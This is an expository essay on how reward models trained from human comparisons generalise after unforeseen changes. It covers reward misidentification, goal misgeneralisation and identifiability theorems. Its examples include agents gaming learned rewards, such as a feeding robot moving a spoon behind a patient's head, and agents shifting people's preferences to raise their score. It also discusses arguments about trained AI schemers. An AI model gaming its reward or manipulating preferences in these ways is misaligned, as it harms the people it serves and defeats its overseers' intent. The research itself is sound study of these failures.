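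Some changes also can't be detected until the agent encounters them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes two such tests in a simple grid world. In one, a door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one. In the other, lava that used to end the run becomes safe to walk on. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never step on it again, and so never discover the shortcut across it.

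Researchers disagree about what makes a change new. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent acts in them, because otherwise researchers could not compare two agents on the same change. Other researchers define novelty relative to an agent's experience. In *NovelGym*'s example, reversing the layout of a room is new to an agent that relies on a fixed layout, but perhaps not to one that navigates by laser sensors.

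What people expected also matters for training on human judgements. A change is unforeseen if neither the judges nor the designers took it into account. Designers who expected the pads to wear could have shown the judges clips of a robot with worn pads.

### Changes that the agent's own learning causes

A robot also meets new situations because it improves, even when its environment stays the same. This is self-induced shift. For example, a kitchen robot that drops every plate early in training never has to deal with a full sink, but later in training it does.

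Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2017 by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. It could sustain extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The rules of Pong had not changed, but the researchers thought that the agent's situations changed as it learned, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. A beginner misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, which may be why the reward model did not learn to reward scoring.

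Judges who are still comparing clips can correct this. They see the endless volleys and prefer clips in which the agent wins a point, and the updated reward model then rewards scoring. In the main experiments, the rate of comparisons fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. The researchers chose this schedule so that the reward model would be good from the start and still adapt as the agent reached new states.

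Continued feedback does not make the reward model right everywhere, though. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Presumably the earlier comparisons had corrected the first agent's tricks as they appeared, and the second agent found others. The same problem arises with language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model's answers gradually move away from those the reward model was trained on, and advises developers to look for answers with unusually high rewards that independent checks do not support.

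Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a shift that an algorithm itself causes. They contrast it with a crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then meets snowy roads, since the program didn't cause the snow. Their term is broader than self-induced shift because it also covers algorithms that change the environment itself. For example, a news recommender can improve its predictions by changing what its readers like. They also point out that training on human feedback has a similar weakness, because an agent might improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. So a change in what people want can come from the agent as well as from outside.

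Continued feedback counters self-induced shift because the agent produces the new situations while the judges are still comparing clips. If the gripper's pads wear smooth a month after the last comparison, the judges have seen no clips of the robot with smooth pads, and the policy has stopped learning. The family can start giving feedback again, but only after somebody notices a problem. That delay is tolerable if the only damage is a few broken glasses, but not if a hearing aid has gone down the drain.

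Restarting the 2017 algorithm would also fit the reward model to the old answers, because it uses every comparison collected so far. If judges used to prefer leftovers in the sink and now want them on the counter, their new answers would contradict their earlier ones, and the loss formula gives both equal weight.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify the two problems differently. They call the shifts that arise from training a reward model and a policy together "tractable", and say developers usually deal with an outdated reward model by collecting fresh comparisons. But they call it a "fundamental" problem that a policy can perform poorly in use even if every reward in training was correct, meaning that fully solving it would require a method that is no longer reinforcement learning from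 human feedback.

### An argument with four premises

The training specification is everything that tells training which behaviour counts as better: the judges' instructions, their comparisons and the reward model fitted to them. The case for saying that it leaves the outcome open after an unforeseen change has four premises:

1. Judges compare only behaviour that occurred in training.
2. Their judgements rest on beliefs about the training environment.
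3. Training scores the agent only in that environment.
4. Reward models and policies that score equally well there can differ elsewhere.

If all four are true, the training specification does not choose between the possible outcomes after a change that it does not cover.

The first premise describes the 2017 method accurately, although some later methods also ask people to judge imagined behaviour. The second premise rules out the reply that a judgement, once made, applies everywhere. Judges who preferred the quick grip to the slow one were relying on the robot having good rubber pads, but the database contains only the two clips and the answer. Applying that answer to a robot with smooth pads means using it outside the conditions in which the judges gave it.

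The third premise holds even though a reward model can calculate a number for any input, including a hearing aid in a sink. No comparison has tested whether that number is sensible, and the policy has never practised in a situation where it mattered. Published results often have the same limit. Kirk and colleagues criticise research on Atari games and on MuJoCo, the simulator used for the 2017 robot tasks, for evaluating policies in the same environment they trained in. High scores are good evidence that the method works in those environments, but they do not measure what happens after a change.

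Two possible policies for the robot illustrate the fourth premise. One carries tableware to the sink, and the other carries anything on the table to the sink. If the table held only tableware throughout training, the two policies behaved identically and earned the same rewards. The hearing aid is the first object they treat differently.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found cases of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that performed equally well on held-back data from the training setting, then stress-tested them in other conditions. The results varied, even between models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices in training. This variation suggests that the training data did not contain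 enough information to choose between the models. If the data had simply been misleading, all the models should have had the same defects.

These models made predictions from examples, as reward models do, so the finding applies to reward models quite directly, but applying it to policies takes a further step. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports the same pattern in reward models for language models. The 25 it compares had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. When two reward models built from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

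If the training specification doesn't determine what the robot does with the hearing aid, then the random seed, the design of the network, any earlier training and the biases of the learning algorithm will.

### Two readings of "says nothing"

People sometimes summarize this conclusion by saying that training "says nothing" about what happens after an unforeseen change. This could mean that no outcome is logically guaranteed, or that the feedback gives no evidence about the outcome. If O is the event that the robot copes well with the change and D is the record of its training, the first claim is that P(O | D) < 1. The second is that P(O | D) = P(O), so learning about the training should not change anyone's expectations.

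The four premises support the first claim, which is hard to dispute. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee about new environments without further assumptions about how they resemble the old ones, because it's easy to construct two environments where nothing learned in one helps in the other. But the same is true of any learning from experience, so nobody can prove that a waiter who has cleared tables for twenty years will manage under an orange lamp.

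The claim that feedback gives no evidence is much stronger, and as a general claim it is false. An untrained robot moves at random and would drop plates under any lamp. A trained robot may also fail under the new lamp, but it is more likely to succeed than the untrained one.

There is a narrower version that does hold. Let A be the policy that carries only tableware and B the policy that carries whatever is on the table. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

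$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A and B behave identically in training, so the record is equally likely under either, and the first fraction on the right is 1. The record therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and they depend on how readily this kind of training produces A rather than B. The feedback has ruled out many policies that drop plates, but it doesn't help us choose between these two. To predict which one the family has, we need to know how neural networks tend to learn.

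The main objection to the stronger claim is that trained agents tend to generalise sensibly to new settings. *π0.5* (2025) tested a robot control model of the same name on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were absent from its training. The tasks included putting dishes in the sink, and the researchers scored them roughly by the share of steps completed. They judged the model successful, although the layouts, the objects and their appearance were all new. However, this is evidence about learned robot policies in general rather than policies trained on comparisons. The designers intended the model to work in unfamiliar homes, so the change was foreseen. Plates in the new homes also presumably fell and slid much as they do elsewhere.

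*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, criticises a related argument. Some writers argue that far more possible goals would lead an AI system to scheme against its developers than would not, and conclude that training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting possibilities. If counting were a good guide, neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since far more networks do that than generalise, yet in practice they usually generalise. In the formula, the mistake is setting P(A)/P(B) by counting policies. In an online discussion of the essay, Belrose accepted that developers can steer behaviour well in the training environment and that the open question is whether this generalises. She thought evidence from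 language models strongly suggests that it will generalise pretty well.

The reply about counting is sound. The example of memorisation supports less than Belrose hopes, because the new examples in such tests usually come from the same source as the training examples, and in an unforeseen change they don't. Researchers who study changed environments are more pessimistic. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues cited policies that performed badly on slightly altered versions of their training environment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still argues that robots in everyday use will eventually meet situations that cause errors, however large and varied their training data, and that even minor shifts may cause them.

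The evidence is also uneven across the five kinds of change. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 42 varied the starting situation and 29 the appearance, but only 19 varied the transition dynamics, and just one varied those alone. One reason is that rearranging or repainting a simulated room is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Kirk and colleagues also note that when the reward varies, as it does when people want something different, the policy often needs some indication of the new goal. Without one, a robot that generalises better from its old comparisons will pursue the old goal more reliably, for example by putting food meant for the hens in the sink.

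### When the old judgements stop being right

*A philosopher's critique of RLHF* (2022), a forum post, transcribes a question that L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, asked at a talk by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described the backflip experiment, and Paul pointed out that the judges already knew what a backflip was. She was worried about entirely new kinds of event, such as a pandemic, the arrival of the internet or a president who ignores the rule of law. People are bad at predicting or describing these in advance, and she argued that when one happens, it can invalidate earlier judgements that one thing is better than another.

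This goes further than the four premises, under which the old comparisons can still be correct for the situations they covered. Suppose judges preferred clips in which the robot carried several people's cups together, because that was quicker. In a pandemic, the family may want each cup kept apart. The old comparisons would then favour the wrong behaviour, and training on a thousand more from the same period would reinforce it.

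One answer is that the pandemic changed the means but not the goal. The family always wanted a clear table and healthy people, and the judges believed that sharing a gripper was harmless. An algorithm that separated the judges' goal from their beliefs, as Marklund and Van Roy's is meant to, might then keep the goal and drop the belief. But this works only if the comparisons showed that the family cared about health, and clips of a robot carrying cups in ordinary times probably didn't. It also fails when people had no settled view to reveal. For example, nobody in 1980 had an opinion about how a search engine should rank websites. A commenter on the post distinguished cases in which the right answer is obvious to people but unknown to the machine from cases in which several answers would be acceptable, so that choosing one partly creates the preference.

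Christian replied to Paul by raising calibrated uncertainty, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that is none of them. The 2017 algorithm illustrates her point because it measures uncertainty by how much its reward models disagree. If three models have never been trained on a hearing aid, they may all confidently treat it as a crumb, and the algorithm would then measure little uncertainty.

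Another commenter didn't see this as an objection to human feedback, because the same method could train a model to ask questions when it is confused about what people want. The post's author replied that the model also has to know when to be confused. He said developers could in theory expose it to many extreme events in training, but he knew of no such research at the time. Asking would probably help with the hearing aid if the robot recognized it as unfamiliar. It would help less with the worn pads, which might show no sign of trouble until the first glass slipped, or with the leftovers, because the kitchen looks the same as before.

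Casper and colleagues also note that people's preferences depend on context and change over time, and they class the difficulty of representing these preferences in a reward function as a fundamental problem. They conclude that human feedback is useful but not a complete framework for developing safe AI, and they recommend combining it with other safety measures that fail in different circumstances, so that one catches what another misses. They admit that such measures may be hard to find, because many of the weaknesses they describe are common to machine learning. For example, a second neural network could watch the robot and stop it when something looked wrong, but if it used the same camera, the orange lamp might confuse both networks.

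## What comparisons leave undetermined

If a few training clips had included a hearing aid on the table, judges could have shown whether the robot should carry only tableware. Some other questions remain open no matter how many comparisons the judges make. In those cases the reward function is partially identifiable, meaning that several versions of it fit even unlimited data equally well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions fit each of many kinds of data, including comparisons. Comparisons leave little undetermined if the judges add up the rewards in each clip, as the 2017 algorithm assumes, but if the judges assess how good the agent's decisions were, a great deal is left undetermined once the environment changes.

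### When a gap does no harm

Let f(R) stand for all the answers that judges would give if R were the reward function they had in mind. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no number of comparisons can tell R₁ from R₂. That need not be a problem. Let g(R) stand for the best policies under R in the environment where the agent will work. Confusing the two reward functions is harmless as long as

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

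Safe shaping meets this condition because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data they studied meet it in the environment the data came from. But g depends on the environment, so two reward functions can have the same best policy while the gripper's pads are new and different best policies once the pads are smooth.

In their framework, a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state, which together form a transition. A reward function can therefore give different rewards for the same grip, depending on whether the glass comes up or slips. A transition is possible if the training environment gives it a probability above zero.

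### What an ideal judge would settle

Consider a judge who scores clips by partial return and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that this judge's answers about all possible clips fix the reward of every possible transition. The proof needs only one kind of comparison, between a one-step clip and an empty clip, whose partial return is zero. If the judge prefers the one-step clip with probability p, then

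$$R(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here β measures how reliably the judge picks the better clip, and β = 1 gives the 2017 formula. If a judge with β = 1 prefers the step to nothing 73 times in 100, the step's reward is about 1, and at 27 times in 100 it is about −1.

Empty clips would puzzle real judges, but pairing a clip with a copy that runs one step longer would give the same information. The 2017 comparisons did not allow this because both clips in a pair had the same length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what effect limits on clip length have in general.

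The theorem leaves open only the rewards of impossible transitions. With new pads, a dropped glass was rare but possible, so the judge's answers fix its reward, and a robot that retrains with smooth pads will learn to grip slowly. If no hearing aid could appear on the table, every transition involving one was impossible, and any reward for those transitions fits the answers. Real data leave more open, since a finite set of clips misses many transitions that could have occurred.

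Comparisons of whole runs determine less about the reward than comparisons of clips, because they reveal the difference between two runs' totals but not how each total is spread over the steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole runs leave two things undetermined: the reward of transitions that no run can reach, and any potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. In the row of seven cells, for example, a robot that starts in the second cell might earn 10 on reaching the treasure, or 2 for each of the five steps toward it and minus 2 for each step back. Every run that reaches the treasure earns a total bonus of 10 under either scheme, so comparing such runs cannot distinguish the two schemes.

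A judge who never makes a mistake would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Always picking the clip with the higher return shows the order of the returns but, in some environments, not the size of the gaps. We might learn that a lifted glass is better than an idle step and a dropped glass is worse, but whether a quick grip is worth the risk also depends on how much worse. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

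The first theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumption about mistakes. Judges may also make mistakes because they are tired or a clip is confusing. An algorithm that treats every disagreement as a sign of a small gap would then learn the wrong gap sizes, and more answers of the same kind would not correct them.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Suppose two clips show a robot using the same quick grip on the same dry glass. In one the robot lifts the glass, and in the other the glass slips. A judge who scores by partial return strongly prefers the first clip. A judge who scores by summed advantage is indifferent, because the robot made the same decision in both and only its luck differed. The second judge's answers reflect how good a quick grip is on average, but they do not separate how good a success is from how bad a slip is.

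Skalse and colleagues call this freedom S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Let P₁ be the transition dynamics in training. Then R₂ is a redistribution of R₁ if both give every action the same average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_1(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_1(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]$$

The table shows three reward functions for the quick grip. Suppose the first is the true one.

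| Reward for lifting | Reward for dropping | Average if 99 in 100 grips succeed | Average if 98 succeed | Average if 80 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 |
| −1 | 189 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 37 |
| 11 | −999 | 0.9 | −9.2 | −191 |

All three reward functions agree while the pads are new. With smooth pads, the quick grip's true average falls below zero, so the robot should stop using it. But under the second reward function, the quick grip becomes far more attractive because the robot now drops more glasses.

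The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. Let P₂ be the new dynamics, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Some redistribution R₂ of the true reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_2(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]=L(s,a)$$

wherever P₁ and P₂ differ. So the learned reward can be arbitrary for every action whose outcomes have new probabilities, even though it fits the old data perfectly.

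The proof takes one action at a time. The rewards for its outcomes must satisfy two equations, one that keeps the old average and one that sets the new average to L. In the example, the unknowns are the rewards for lifting and dropping. Because the old and new probabilities differ, the equations are independent and always have a solution. When L is 37, the reward is −1 for lifting and 189 for dropping.

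The theorem covers any data that depend on the reward only through the action values Q. This includes advantages, and therefore the answers of a judge who compares summed advantages. It does not cover ideal comparisons of partial return, which determine the rewards for lifting and dropping separately. So how much the judgements leave undetermined when the dynamics change depends on what judges mean by "better". The subjects who judged the delivery van did not exactly fit either account, so neither theorem fully describes real judges.

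Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data leaves less undetermined than using either alone, provided the two leave different things open. For example, action values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while the exact totals of whole runs rule out redistribution but not all shaping. They expect data from more than one environment to help as well.

Leaving the next state out of the reward function might look like a solution, since redistribution is then impossible. The 2017 reward model already has this form. But another ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shaping and redistribution can combine into a term that depends only on the state and the action:

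$$R_2(s,a)=R_1(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_1(s,a)}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

The middle term is an average under the old dynamics P₁, and it stays in the reward after the dynamics change. If Φ is each state's value in training, R₂ is the old advantage. The 2017 algorithm learns this advantage when judges compare clips by advantage, so the failure can occur without a reward as odd as 189 for dropping a glass.

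### A collapsed bridge

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the other side of a river. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The bridge route takes two steps, one to the near end of the bridge and one across it, for a return of 8. The road takes three steps, for a return of 7. Judges who know this prefer the bridge.

Then the bridge collapses. The second step now drops the robot into the river, which subtracts a further 20 and ends the run, so the bridge route's true return falls to −22. Nobody updates the reward model, but the robot can retrain in the changed environment.

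| Reward the robot trains on | Bridge route | Road | What it learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, before the collapse | 8 | 7 | Bridge |
| True reward, after the collapse | −22 | 7 | Road |
| Old advantages | 0 | −1 | Bridge |
| True step and goal rewards, with x for the river | x − 2 | 7 | Road, unless x is above 9 |
| State and action only, with the 10 credited to the step across | 8 | 7 | Bridge |

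With the old advantages, choosing the road at the start scores 7 − 8 = −1, and every other step on either route scores 0. However long the robot practises, it can fall into the river every time and still get the highest total available. Retraining doesn't help because the reward already contains the judges' belief that the bridge leads to the goal.

A robot with the true step and goal rewards does better. No clip could have shown a fall, so even an ideal judge's answers don't determine the reward x for a fall. But the robot can choose correctly without the right x, because any value up to 9 makes the road at least as good. It would choose wrongly only if the reward model rated drowning almost as highly as reaching the goal, which seems unlikely, though the judges' answers don't rule it out. The exact value of x would matter if the road had its own risk of a fall, because the robot would then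 have to weigh that risk against the other disadvantages.

The last row shows that even a reward model with no shaping can fail. If it scores only the state and the action, it may give the goal's reward of 10 to the action of stepping across. In training, every run still gets the right total, but after the collapse the robot gets the 10 for stepping into the river.

Shaping alone does no harm here. Suppose the reward model's potential is 8 at the start, 9 at the near end of the bridge, and 0 at the goal and in the river. If the bonus for each step depends on the state it actually leads to, the bridge route earns x − 10 and the road earns −1, so the robot again takes the road unless x is above 9. The old advantages fail because they fix the bonus in advance, assuming that the second step reaches the goal. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao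 and Yu, 2022) gives the same explanation for why rewards learned from demonstrations often fail in a changed environment.

If the bridge is gone but the start looks the same as before, a policy that hasn't been retrained will still try to cross, however good the reward model is. If the robot can see that the bridge is gone, the judges' comparisons don't determine how it will respond.

### New dynamics, new discount rates and new starting states

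Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that when all of the usual models of how an expert acts leave redistribution and shaping undetermined, none can guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies under new dynamics or a new discount rate. They also showed that any of these models that guarantees the right optimal policies in training also guarantees them for new starting states.

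The guarantee holds for new starting states because a best policy already contains the best action for every state. However, Skalse and Abate assume that the agent could reach every state in training, so forty glasses after a party count as a new starting state only if the table could already have held forty glasses. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy for the learned reward, and a trained neural network may still fail at a table it has rarely seen.

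Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how differently they rank policies in a given environment. They proved that if the data leave redistribution open, then after any change in the dynamics, even a small change in a single state, some reward functions that fit the old data differ from each other by the full 1. In 2023, they had presumed that a small change in the dynamics or the discount rate would leave the best policies similar, but their later work shows that nothing guarantees this.

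The third reward function in the table of grips shows how this can happen. It gives 11 for lifting a glass and −999 for dropping one. When 99 grips in 100 succeed, these amounts almost cancel, and the average is 0.9. If only 98 succeed, the average falls to −9.2, although the true average barely moves. With larger rewards and penalties, an even smaller change in the success rate would be equally damaging.

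Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three outcomes, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for trying to move right. If the signs are reversed for left, both average −1 for trying to move left, so both favour moving right. If the floor dries and every move goes straight, the second reward function favours moving left.

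The discount rate causes a similar problem wherever the data leave shaping undetermined and the agent's actions affect what happens. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or by way of B, and its reward is changed by adding 990 for going from A to B and subtracting 1,000 for going from B to C. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, the subtraction is worth 990 at A, and the two changes cancel. If the agent instead discounts by 2% a step, the changes make the detour worth 10 more, which may be enough to change its route. Comparisons of whole runs from A could not have revealed these changes, because at the 1% rate they leave the totals the same. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, since designers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

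All of these theorems assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and a correct model of how the judge or expert behaves. Real comparisons are few and real judges are inconsistent, so the theorem about ideal comparisons describes the best that comparisons of partial return could achieve. The theorems about transfer describe the worst case, because they prove that a badly wrong reward function fits the data but not that an algorithm is likely to learn it. Skalse and Abate allow that the prospects could be better if the true reward is probably simple, such as one that rewards only a few transitions, and the algorithm is biased towards such rewards.

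That reply works well against the stranger examples, since it's hard to see why a neural network would learn to give a reward of 189 for a broken glass when a small penalty fits just as well. The reply works less well against the old advantages in the bridge example, which the 2017 algorithm routinely learns if judges compare decisions.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to keep the old advantages out of the reward is to make it depend only on the state, not on the action. Such a reward cannot favour the bridge over the road at the start, because both choices begin in the same state. It can favour the bridge only through the states that follow. When the bridge collapses, those states change, and a retrained robot gets different rewards.

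Fu, Luo and Levine developed this idea for demonstrations in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted a reward that someone could learn in a laboratory and use in a home. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy together with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy. For each step it calculates

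$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s')+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here D is the estimated probability that the step is the expert's, and π is the policy. The function g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs the shaping. The designer discards h before using g elsewhere, much as Marklund and Van Roy's method sets aside the judge's expectations.

According to *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Fu's group proved that g, h and f can recover the true reward, the value and the advantage, respectively, if every action has only one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that g matches the true reward only up to a constant. If the agent decides when a run ends, this constant can result in the agent being rewarded for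 looping.

The condition on outcomes excludes the kitchen, where the same grip sometimes lifts a glass and sometimes drops it. How the states connect also matters. Skalse and colleagues note that simpler reward functions usually limit shaping without removing it, depending on the structure of the environment. Suppose a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white. A false reward of 5 on black squares and −5 on white ones cancels out over each pair of moves (with discounting, the amounts differ slightly), so it doesn't change the best policy, even though it depends only on the state. If the robot later becomes able to stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect 5 at every step. A guarantee of transfer therefore requires a training environment whose states connect in enough different ways to expose such a pattern.

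*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) describes two simulated tasks that Fu's group used to test transfer. In the first, an agent learned from demonstrations to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go around the right. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to run forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. They set the gear ratio of these legs' joints to 1, compared with 150 for the others, which made the disabled joints about 150 times harder to move.

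There were no demonstrations of either changed task, so a new policy had to learn from the old reward by trial and error. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL did far better on these tasks than GAIL, a method that imitates an expert without recovering a reward suitable for changed dynamics. When the environment did not change, the two methods imitated the expert about equally well.

Arnob's account of the different versions of AIRL is more informative than the comparison with GAIL. AIRL imitated best when its reward depended on both state and action, but that version failed to retrain the policy in the changed tasks. The state-only version succeeded in those tasks but imitated poorly. Because both versions use the same method, this suggests that restricting the reward to the state made transfer possible. The restriction may not inherently worsen imitation, since Arnob's own variant of the algorithm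 imitated best with a state-only reward.

These are only two tasks, and both suit the restriction because an observer can read their goals, reaching a place and moving forward, from the state, as long as it includes the robot's speed. The experiments also used demonstrations instead of human comparisons. A reward model for comparisons could take the same form, with f summed over each clip, and this would suit judges who compare advantages. It would still need data about the relevant states. In the bridge example, a state-only reward that is correct for every state visited in training avoids the problem with the old advantages, but the training data doesn't cover the river.

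Some goals do not depend on the state alone. The simulated robot tasks usually penalise large motor forces, and that penalty depends on the action. A family may want the robot to handle an heirloom glass gently, even if a rough grip would leave it in the same place undamaged. They may also want the robot to knock before entering a bedroom, so the reward for entering would depend on what it did earlier. Luo and colleagues consider restricting the reward to the state too strict for this kind of reason. Their alternative lets the reward depend on a compressed description of the state and action, trained to contain as little information as possible about the next state. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, it learned rewards closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

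A designer can also rewrite such goals by adding to the state. If the state records the robot's last action, a state-only reward can penalise rough grips, and if it records whether the robot has knocked, the reward can depend on that. Skalse and colleagues note that this is usually a formality when people describe a task but may not work for learning, because the data may not show the extra parts of the state. Recording the last action also weakens the protection. The reward can then favour an action one step after the robot takes it, regardless of where it led, so a reward for stepping onto the bridge could survive the collapse.

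## When correct judgements teach the wrong goal

The transfer theorems describe the worst case, and experiments give some idea of what happens in practice. These experiments usually use a synthetic judge that knows the true reward, so any failures cannot come from the judge misunderstanding the task.

### A wrong reward, a wrong goal or a lost skill

If the table-clearing robot does something its family did not want, the reward model may be the cause. In the clips that judges preferred, the robot spent a lot of time near the sink, because that is where plates go, so the reward model may have learned to reward the robot for keeping its gripper close to the sink. This model would predict the judges' answers well, but a robot that trained on it might hold its gripper over the sink all day. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward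 Learning*, call this reward misidentification, which they define as learning a reward that has a low error on test data but leads to poor performance, measured by the true reward, when an agent optimises it.

The reward model may instead correctly give reward only for carrying tableware to the sink, while the policy has learned to carry everything there, including the hearing aid. This is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as occurring when an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

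The robot may also fail at its task under the new lamp. If it closes its gripper on empty air, it has lost a skill without gaining a new goal.

| Failure | What went wrong | What the training reward gives the bad behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misidentification | The reward model pays for the wrong thing | A high score | Judges compare examples of the bad behaviour, the algorithm refits the reward model, and the policy trains again |
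| Goal misgeneralisation | The policy learned a goal that matched the reward only in training | A low score | The policy practises in situations where the two goals differ, and the old comparisons can stay |
| Loss of competence | The policy cannot cope with the new conditions | A low score | The policy practises in the new conditions with the same reward |

The last two repairs work without new judgements only if the reward model is also right in the new situations. If no clip showed a hearing aid, judges will probably have to compare new clips that do.

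The third column of the table separates a wrong reward from the other two failures. Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill is harder. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing the explanation that the agent was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule that had no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy had a goal when it reliably went to the target's old location, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers mostly suggest a plausible goal and check whether the behaviour fits it.

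Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little further training would enable it to do the task.

### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, spoons food into a patient's mouth, or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. They produced 324 runs of each task by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of runs and always picked the one with the higher true reward. This gave 52,326 correct comparisons for each task, all between whole runs instead of short clips. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained one policy on that model and another on the true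 reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward model was at fault in these results, not weak training of the policies. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124 for feeding, for example), so the policies had done well by the reward they were trained on.

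The feeding robot shows how this can happen. One input to its reward model is the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose d is how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values once it has gone past. The true reward subtracts the distance, which is d without its sign, while the learned reward subtracts d itself. The two agree when the spoon is in front of the face, since a spoon 20 cm away loses 20 points under either. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward subtracts 10 points, but the learned one adds 10. The robot therefore earned more for moving the spoon toward the back of the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

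Nearly all the runs in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the comparisons gave little reason to choose the distance over the signed difference. The test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour, so they could not expose the mistake either. The reaching arm had a similar problem. Fast-moving joints happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast, which no run in the data had done.

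In all of these experiments, the environment stayed the same, and the policy's own learning took it to states that the comparisons did not cover. The results are therefore evidence about what happens when an agent optimises a learned reward hard, but they don't directly show what happens when gripper pads wear down or a lamp is replaced. A reward model with this kind of error could also fail after an outside change, for example if the patient's chair faced the other way.

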